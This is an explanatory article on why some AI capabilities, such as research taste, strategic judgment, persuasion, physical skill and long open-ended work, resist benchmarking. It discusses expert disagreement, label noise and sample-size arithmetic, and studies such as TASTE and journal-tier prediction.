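# Measuring AI capabilities that resist benchmarking: research judgment, strategy, persuasion, physical skill and long open-ended work

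## What a benchmark needs, and which capabilities lack it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and companies, governments and forecasters use them to judge what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Benchmarks suit mathematics, science questions and programming, where someone can write down the correct answer beforehand or a computer can check it. They work much less well for choosing good research, making strategic decisions, running an open-ended project for weeks, persuading people and doing skilled manual work, because these have no answer key. All of these abilities bear on how AI will affect the economy.

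### From tasks to a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is the ability the researcher wants to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. The task is what the model has to do, and the metric turns its responses into a number, usually by comparing them with the ground truth (the correct answer or true outcome).

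HumanEval, a programming benchmark, is a simple case. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 short problems by hand. Each gives the model the opening line of a function and a description in English. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Each problem has about 7.7 of these checks, called unit tests, on average, and an attempt counts only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues chose tests over a single reference solution because many programs can do the same job. When they scored programs by their resemblance to a reference solution, wrong programs often got higher marks than right ones.

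A language model can give a different response each time, so one attempt says little. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts pass, then for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The fraction is the probability that all k picks are failures, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. On one problem the model had a 17% chance of success per attempt, or about 34 passes in 200. That gives 17% for k = 1 and roughly 85% for k = 10. Over the whole benchmark the model, an early OpenAI system called Codex, solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Both numbers are correct, and they describe quite different ways of using the model.

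### Four requirements

This design depends on a known answer, attempts that are easy to repeat, a short task and a test that harms nobody. HumanEval easily meets all four requirements. Its tests define what counts as a correct answer. Two hundred attempts at each of 164 problems produce 32,800 programs, which a computer can mark but a panel of engineers could not. A typical solution is a few lines long. A wrong one does no damage, although Chen and colleagues ran the programs in an isolated environment in case one interfered with the machine.

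Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives a similar list for tasks that are easy to check: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results correlate closely with solution quality. Wei claims that virtually every popular benchmark of the preceding ten years fits this description. The review by Bean and colleagues also suggests that benchmark builders have mostly chosen tasks that are easy to mark. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, 13% used any human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

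Marking goes wrong even in coding. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from public software projects; the model has to change the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so correct fixes failed. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), estimated that about 30% of the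 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Engineers can check these bug fixes by running the code, so a fair marking scheme for a research agenda or a corporate strategy must be harder to write.

### What a score can and cannot support

A benchmark can also lose its value after publication through contamination, which occurs when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up. OpenAI probed three models from different developers for traces of SWE-bench Verified. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the human-written fix, including the line numbers. A high score from such a model may reflect memory more than skill.

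A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the first and fifth best models by the statistical noise to get a ratio R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. On 29 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or more, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The count depends on how one estimates the noise. Other settings moved most benchmarks into a different band but left the ranking much the same. Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test questions private did not protect against saturation, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks. Saturation can be good news, since a valid test at its ceiling may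 mean that models have mastered the task, but the test can't measure further progress.

Replacing the worn-out questions gets harder as models improve. In the formal model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, because they all pass easier questions and all fail much harder ones. New questions at that level have to come from a small pool of experts. Esposito and Zhang assume rather than derive that the cost of new questions rises ever more steeply, but it seems right that the cost rises.

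Many scores also lack a human baseline, the performance of people on the same task under stated conditions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison with people. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether a model that scores 70% is far ahead of professionals or far behind them. A baseline also depends on which people took part, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, the resources they could use and how the testers recruited them.

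The deepest difficulty is knowing what a score means. Nearly every benchmark measures a proxy for the capability of interest. Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is named for. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is often described as a test of PhD-level science. On a 2026 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said that doing well on GPQA shows only that a model can answer self-contained questions like those in GPQA, and that how much it helps a working scientist is a separate matter. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski admitted that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than had appeared by the time models got half of them right.

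Psychologists have ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to AI. Scores on two mathematics tests should agree with each other (convergent validity) more than they agree with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is hard to show for AI because scores on nominally different subjects rise and fall together, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out. This may be because of a general ability, or because developers work on every subject at once. Either way, a rising score on a test with "strategy" in its title is not enough to show that the test measures strategy.

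### Five capabilities that fail the requirements

Many tests exist for some kinds of work and few or none for others. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks by the 41 general work activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, have no benchmark. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two, one of which is the bar exam. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in tests of agents, AI models that take many steps with tools to reach a goal. These tests concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, and largely neglect interaction with other people.

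Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Tests of it lack a known answer at the time of testing. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, though it takes years to find out whether it benefits the population. Usually nobody carries out the rejected proposals, so there is nothing to compare the chosen one with. Expert graders could give a verdict sooner, but they often disagree. Tests of AI research are also expensive to repeat, because realistic experiments need large amounts of computing.

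Strategic judgment also lacks a complete answer key, and its decisions are even harder to repeat. A company that buys a rival cannot rerun the year to see what would have happened if it hadn't. Luck can also make a poor decision look good. Written business cases come closest to a conventional test. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), models averaged 70.9% on questions about identifying business opportunities, their weakest activity, and scored near the ceiling on well-defined analysis. But a case study supplies the relevant facts, and nobody bears the consequences of the decision.

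Long open-ended projects are hard to benchmark because they are slow and expensive to run, and their open-endedness also makes them hard to score. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode benchmark, an AI must rebuild an existing program without access to its source code. Based on the evidence Epoch AI had at the time of the podcast, Adamczewski guesses that the largest task the models could definitely do would take an unaided engineer several weeks. A computer can still score tasks this long because the original program determines every correct output. Most projects of that length have no original to compare against. The client's wishes change, several different results would be acceptable, and some mistakes show only after delivery. Epoch AI mentions an extreme case, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Running the café takes months and considerable money, and provides only a single example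 of how the agent performs.

Real-world persuasion is hard to benchmark because a realistic test could harm people. Researchers can in principle observe whether a message changed what people believe, what they bought or how they voted. But the most realistic test would have an AI system try to persuade people who do not know they are in an experiment, on a subject they care about, and if it succeeded, it would have manipulated them. Volunteers can consent, but they know they are being studied, which makes the test less realistic.

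Testing physical skill is slow and costly because a robot or a person has to perform each attempt in real time with real materials, and errors can break equipment or injure someone. Physical skill also includes guiding another person through a task. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that talking a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken machine on a factory floor did not yet seem within AI's reach. A written quiz about machine repair would be cheaper, but it would test a different capability.

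### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The gap between the quiz and the repair is called tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), starts from cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to say how, and may ride well while holding an entirely mistaken theory of how they do it.

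Polanyi extended the idea to intellectual skills. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks, but that knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside with a teacher's guidance. Instructions are incomplete, and learners have to discover by their own effort what the teacher could not put into words.

That gap also affects people who write tests. A written question needs a situation described in words and a rule for telling good answers from bad. An experienced doctor or mechanic who cannot say which cues they respond to may leave the decisive cue out of the description, or state it so plainly that spotting it no longer takes skill. The marking scheme then gives credit for the part of the expertise that experts can state, which is also the part most likely to be in textbooks and therefore in a model's training data.

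Some tacit skills can still be tested. Nobody can fully explain how they recognise a face, but photographs labelled with names test the skill well because the names provide the ground truth. Tacit skills are harder to test when their results are also slow, expensive or dangerous to observe, as they often are in a laboratory, boardroom or workshop.

### Why forecasters care, and what stands in for the answer key

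Forecasts of AI's impact depend heavily on these capabilities. Epoch AI expects more serious disruption of the labour market if AI moves from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs, and some scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development require it to do AI research well. Extrapolating from the skills with good benchmarks is risky. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which would leave the unmeasured skills behind the measured ones. But Epoch AI thinks models may have begun to improve at everything at once. Conventional benchmarks cannot settle this, because they almost entirely test skills that are easy to verify.

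Researchers have therefore looked for other things to score against. For research taste, they use expert opinion, track how published ideas later fared, or run the proposed experiments. Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that have not yet occurred, so the answers cannot leak beforehand and become known as events unfold. Strategy and negotiation games have clear results and allow many rounds. In live contests, AI and human experts are judged the same way. Google, for example, submitted solutions anonymously to the graders of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Burnham on the Epoch AI podcast called an amazing benchmark. For long projects, researchers record how much skilled human time a task takes, or ask whether a client would accept the result. Field trials and workplace records show what changes when people get an AI system, and experiments with volunteers show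 some of this for persuasion and hands-on work. Burnham expects such scores to cost more and take longer to get than those from automated tests, and he finds that acceptable.

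## Why the right answer is often missing

The right answer can be missing because experts disagree, the outcome takes years to appear, nobody sees where another choice would have led, luck decides individual results, or people behave differently when tested. Academic peer review has most of these problems, and its organisers have measured some of them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees to see whether their decisions matched.

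### Experts disagree

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs. Both committees judged the same 166 papers and reached opposite decisions on 43 of them (25.9%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they agreed on only 22 of these, so rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. This estimate is rough because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence think the share that would be accepted again could be anywhere from about 38% to 64%.

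The 2021 experiment was larger and had similar results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 23.0% figure counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, it rises to 26.6%. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

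Many of the splits involved borderline papers. The organisers asked the senior reviewers who had handled the split papers about the decisions. In 48% of answers, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The two committees disagreed on 24 papers even though each was unanimous, so unanimity among a handful of experts is weaker evidence than it may seem.

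Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. In their model, the score that reviewer j gives paper i is

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij,

where f is the quality that all reviewers see, b is the reviewer's general leniency, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, then, about half of the variation in scores is personal opinion. Test builders with nothing better to go on often use expert opinion as the ground truth anyway, as Baig, Joren and Benton did in *TASTE* (2026), a test of judgment about AI safety proposals.

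### The outcome arrives years later

Disagreement would matter less if events soon showed who was right. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of the 414 accepted papers. The reviewers' quality scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among rejected papers the correlation was 0.22, which suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. Citations are a crude measure of value, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Even this limited feedback took seven years, by which time an AI model scored in this way would be obsolete.

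Researchers have the same trouble judging their own ideas. In *Research Taste Exercises*, AI researcher Chris Olah points out that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. He suggests exercises that give them far more feedback, but accepts that most of it will be less reliable than what they would learn by carrying out the idea.

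### Nobody sees the option not taken

Rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so peer review offers an unusual, though partial, view of what happens to discarded options. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 papers that the 2014 conference rejected. One of those 680 had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Nobody knows how many citations the rejected papers would have received with the publicity of a major conference.

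A choice can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes how athletes who make a team receive coaching, funding and starts, while those left out lose the chance to produce comparable results. A selector who can't judge talent could therefore see the chosen athletes improve and conclude that the choice was good. A company that picks one product and underfunds the alternatives has the same problem. Forecasters can ask conditional questions, such as what profits will be if a merger goes ahead, but they can check a forecast only if its condition is met.

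### Luck outweighs skill in a single result

Suppose one manager makes the right call 60% of the time and another flips a coin. Over ten yes-or-no decisions, the coin flipper gets six or more right 38% of the time, and the better manager gets five or fewer right 37% of the time. Anyone choosing between them based on these records would often pick the wrong one.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that companies regularly mistake luck for skill. In the McKinsey interview *Strategic decisions: When can you trust your gut?*, he said that some leaders have a reputation for great successes only because they took chances that reasonable people would have avoided. Selection then favours lucky risk takers, and hindsight convinces them and their colleagues that their instincts are sound. A test that used famous executives' decisions as its answer key would count some lucky gambles as right answers.

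### People react to the test

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment had this problem. The committees did not know that a second committee was reading the same paper, but the authors had to know, because they received two sets of reviews. The organisers asked them to answer each set independently, but some authors focused on the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. Committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers and 25.8% of the others, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the authors' behaviour may explain the difference. Authors outside the experiment were also more likely to withdraw after seeing their first reviews, probably because they had only one chance of acceptance.

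Those authors were only saving time. People have stronger reasons to change their behaviour when a test affects their job or when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. Researchers could keep the test secret, but that raises problems of consent and harm.

### When expert judgment deserves trust

Expert opinion is a reasonable substitute for a missing answer if the experts have had a chance to become good at the task. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes when that is likely. Klein had spent his career studying skilled firefighters and nurses, and Kahneman had spent his studying errors of judgment. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions. There must be stable relationships between the cues a person can notice and what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

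Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how they knew, but the babies' later condition provided the ground truth. A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Poker is regular in this sense because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any one of them may lose. Picking individual shares does not qualify, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with share picking, citing a study in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

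Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true.

Only some research tasks meet the conditions. A researcher who designs a small experiment may see within a day whether it worked, and can do this hundreds of times. One who chooses a research programme waits months or years for feedback, and by then many other things have affected the result. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. A scientist's opinion may therefore be a good label for a question about experimental design but a poor one for a question about which field will matter in ten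 years, and a test that mixes the two will be hard to interpret.

Strategy does worse. In the McKinsey interview, Klein said that market entry, acquisitions and research investments do not take place in highly regular environments, but he thought there was enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition. Kahneman was more wary of intuition, especially for nearly unique decisions. Klein may be right about the few executives who have bought thirty similar companies.

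Asking experts how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, because people feel sure of any coherent story. In the NeurIPS data, reviewers' confidence did predict an accepted paper's citations better than their quality scores did (a correlation of 0.25). But Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which also tend to attract citations.

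Where the conditions don't hold, an AI system could also be better than the experts whose opinions make up the answer key. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the people were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. If the formulas had been scored on how often they agreed with the people, they would have lost marks each time they were right and the people were wrong.

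### The ceiling that noisy labels put on a score

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose experts label a set of two-way questions, such as which of two proposals is better, and each label is right with probability r. A judge, human or AI, is right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. The judge agrees with a label when both are right, which has probability pr, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1−p)(1−r). With only two options, two wrong answers must be the same answer. So

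agreement = pr + (1−p)(1−r).

Nobody can observe r directly, but the experts' agreement with each other gives an estimate. If two experts are equally good, then p = r, and 80% agreement means r² + (1−r)² = 0.8. Assuming experts do better than chance, r = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.887, so each expert is right about 89% of the time. A judge who is always right would score only about 89% against one expert's labels, and a judge who is right 70% of the time would score about 65.5%.

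The formula can also be written as

agreement − ½ = (2r − 1)(p − ½).

Label noise shrinks every judge's lead over chance by the same factor, here about 0.77. The judges stay in the same order, but the gaps between them narrow and become harder to detect. The ceiling on measured accuracy falls quickly as experts agree less. It is about 82% when they agree 70% of the time and about 72% when they agree 60% of the time.

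Knowing how accurate a benchmark's labels are helps researchers decide whether to pay for better ones. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that about 97.1% of its labels are correct, based on 197 clips that one person listened to again. A model that scored much higher than that would be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not yet limiting its score.

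### Shared errors, and questions with no right answer

The formula fails when the judge and the labels make the same mistakes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 90% of the labels are right. A perfect judge scores 90%. A judge that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90%, by repeating every wrong label and making its other mistakes where the labels are right. Shared errors can also put the wrong system first. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that when an image recognition test contains many wrong labels, the model with the highest score is less likely to be the best on corrected labels.

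The estimate of r is also unreliable when experts share errors. Suppose two equally good experts are both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 20%, and only one is right on the rest. They agree 80% of the time, as before, but each is right only 70% of the time. In principle, 80% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 10% to 90%. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree without knowing which papers were good. People who trained in the same field and read the same journals probably share some errors too, so the 89% in the example may be too high.

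AI judges, which researchers use to mark open-ended work cheaply, often share the mistakes of the models they mark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. When one model marked the others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

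Adding more AI judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent judges. In a panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, the average correlation was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

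Some questions have no right answer, so r has no meaning for them. Two reviewers may value originality differently without either being mistaken. On GoEmotions, a test of recognising emotions in text, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error is irreducible because people label the same text differently. For such questions, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a system against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, instead of comparing it with the majority. The average measures how well the system matches a typical rater, not whether its answers are true.

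Another kind of question has a right answer that nobody can obtain, and a mistake does as much harm when the case is hard as when it is easy. Resnick and colleagues find no justified method for these questions, and a panel of three raters can rank two systems in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly. They consider such questions uncommon, but strategic decisions seem to be an important example. Whether an acquisition will make money has a right answer, but nobody knows it when the company has to decide, and the loss is just as large if most experts would have made the same mistake.

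### How many decisions it takes to detect skill

Even with perfect labels, modest skill takes a long time to show. Consider again the judge who is right 60% of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives the number of decisions needed to tell a success rate p₁ from a benchmark rate p₀:

N ≥ [ (z₁√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1−p₁))) / |p₁ − p₀| ]².

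Here p₀ is 0.5, the success rate of a coin flip, and p₁ is 0.6. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a two-sided test at the 5% level, so someone who is only guessing has a 5% chance of seeming to differ from a coin. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting a judge who is right 60% of the time. The top of the fraction is 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49, or about 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 decisions, or 204 with the correction that NIST describes for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts.

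Greater skill takes fewer decisions to detect. The same formula gives 47 decisions for a judge who is right 70% of the time and 20 for one who is right 80%. Noisy labels increase the number needed. If the labels are right 89% of the time, a judge who is right 60% of the time scores only 57.7%, and the number of decisions rises from 194 to about 325.

An executive who makes four major strategic decisions a year would need more than 48 years to reach 194. The calculation also assumes that results are independent, but decisions made in the same boom or recession are not, so the number needed is higher. An AI model can make 194 decisions in an hour, but it is hard to find that many with known outcomes that are not already in its training data.

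## Scoring research judgment against experts and later publications

Research decisions with known outcomes are scarce, so several teams have instead scored AI models against the recorded judgment of a research community. The record can be ratings collected for the test, the journals that accepted a paper, the citations it attracted, or the papers a field went on to publish. In each case, a model scores well by agreeing with the community, even where the community is wrong.

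### How TASTE turns opinions into an answer key

Each question in TASTE, the test of judgment about AI safety proposals, presents two proposals that nobody has carried out. The right answer is the one an experienced researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues had a model write the proposals. They started with 93 real ones that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have prompted these proposals, such as what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through. The team added some questions and kept 45. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total.

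Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and scored each one from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual rating and four for discussion.

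The two pairs did not talk to each other, so the team could check one pair's preferences against the other's. Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed only 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better. Agreement rose to 68% when the team kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Neither discussion nor filtering by confidence raised agreement much alone, and averaging the two partners' scores without discussion produced only 57% agreement.

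The label-noise formula turns these rates into estimates of how often each researcher is right, if the researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes.

| Preferences kept | Agreement with other researchers | Comparisons | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 328 | 62% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 70 | 71% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 285 | no better than chance |
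| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 58 | 80% |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 pairs | 87% |

The improvement to 68% is based on 58 comparisons, so some of it could be luck. But agreement rose for all seven researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion, although for one the new figure comes from just two comparisons.

For the final benchmark, the team took every pair of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence after discussion, including pairs in which the proposals were written for different questions. It kept the 166 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

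The human baseline is partly simulated because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, the team drew a score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. Excluding ties, these simulated preferences matched the label 77.4% of the time. When the team chose at random which proposal pairs to drop to enforce the ten-appearance limit, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional estimate of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

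### Model scores that look like guessing

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general agent tests, scored 51% and 48%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points and a best score of 60%, which is close to what chance would produce. Nineteen coins, each flipped 92 times, would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the luckiest coin would typically score about 60%. This comparison is rough because models share mistakes and some proposals recur in many pairs, but it means that readers can learn very little from the ranking. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. As it spent more effort on reasoning, its score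 rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it rated one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions.

If the labels are right 87% of the time, Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 64%, with an error range of 50% to 77%. Before this correction, Fable 5's lead over chance is 10 points and the researchers' lead is 27. Label noise shrinks both leads by the same factor, so Fable 5's lead is a little over a third of the researchers' however accurate the labels are.

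Part of the shortfall comes from not following instructions more than from poor taste. Raters were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. The models got the same instructions but often considered this anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs that shared one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models gained an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs.

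The human baseline is also generous, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. The result therefore shows that the best model did worse than researchers did after a discussion. Without the four most repeated proposals, 52 pairs remain, the human estimate falls to about 70%, and Fable 5 scores 62%. That is too few pairs to reliably detect an 8-point gap.

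Newer models did not do clearly better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. Seven models scored below chance (50%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. A score below chance may be bad luck, or the model may consistently apply a standard that differs from the researchers'.

### Journal prestige

Decades of journal decisions provide far more expert judgments than any panel could. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journal rank as the answer key in eight fields. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers. The team took articles published after June 2025, reduced each to its research question and theoretical framing, and asked which tier it came from, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

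In management, the team also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who averaged 36.2%. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 articles (out of 120) where the vote was not tied. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%. The team then fine-tuned several models (trained them further) on 4,479 other articles labelled by tier. The best of these, a small model with 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2%. Across the eight fields, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

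The small model had thousands of labelled examples of this exact task, while the editors had no practice with feedback, so the result doesn't show that the model has better taste than a panel of editors. Much of the frontier models' trouble was in deciding where one tier ends and the next begins. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in a single tier. But when Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches side by side, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, not far behind a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at 84.3%. The editors had the same difficulty with boundaries, agreeing moderately about the order of the articles but hardly at all about the exact tier.

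A model could do well on this test by learning which topics and phrases prestigious journals tend to publish. Gong and colleagues reply that models of different designs did well or poorly in the same fields, and that models without fine-tuning stayed near chance, which they would not have done if surface cues revealed the tier. This reply is not convincing, because fine-tuning is how a model would learn those cues. The team's other experiments give mixed evidence. When the team cut the pitches to short statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Models trained on management articles averaged only 32% to 38% in the other fields. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones.

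Much of what the models learned therefore seems specific to one field and period. Gong and colleagues accept that journal tier is only a proxy for merit, and that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. They suggest using the models to sort submissions and having people judge the cases where a model is unsure. But a model might confidently reject work simply because it looks unlike anything the top journals have published.

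### Citation speed

Citations come from a field's working researchers rather than its editors. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite as an earlier measure of research taste, ranks papers by citation velocity, or how quickly they gather citations. The idea is that researchers soon cite work that helps them make progress.

The test used 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. A model reduced each paper to its core idea, without the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs to produce a ranking, which was checked against the papers' actual ranking by how fast they gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting this ranking, even when told that citations were the only goal. Short summaries may leave out details that determine whether a method works, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's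 ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the actual one even when it read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

Fashion can distort citation velocity. A method that many people can reuse immediately gathers citations faster than a deep result that few can build on, and a paper in a crowded area has more potential citers. TastyBench itself calls citation velocity a flawed measure. Gong and colleagues add that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are not available when researchers decide whether to pursue an idea. The test also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so it could not show whether a model recognises an unpromising idea.

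### What the field did next

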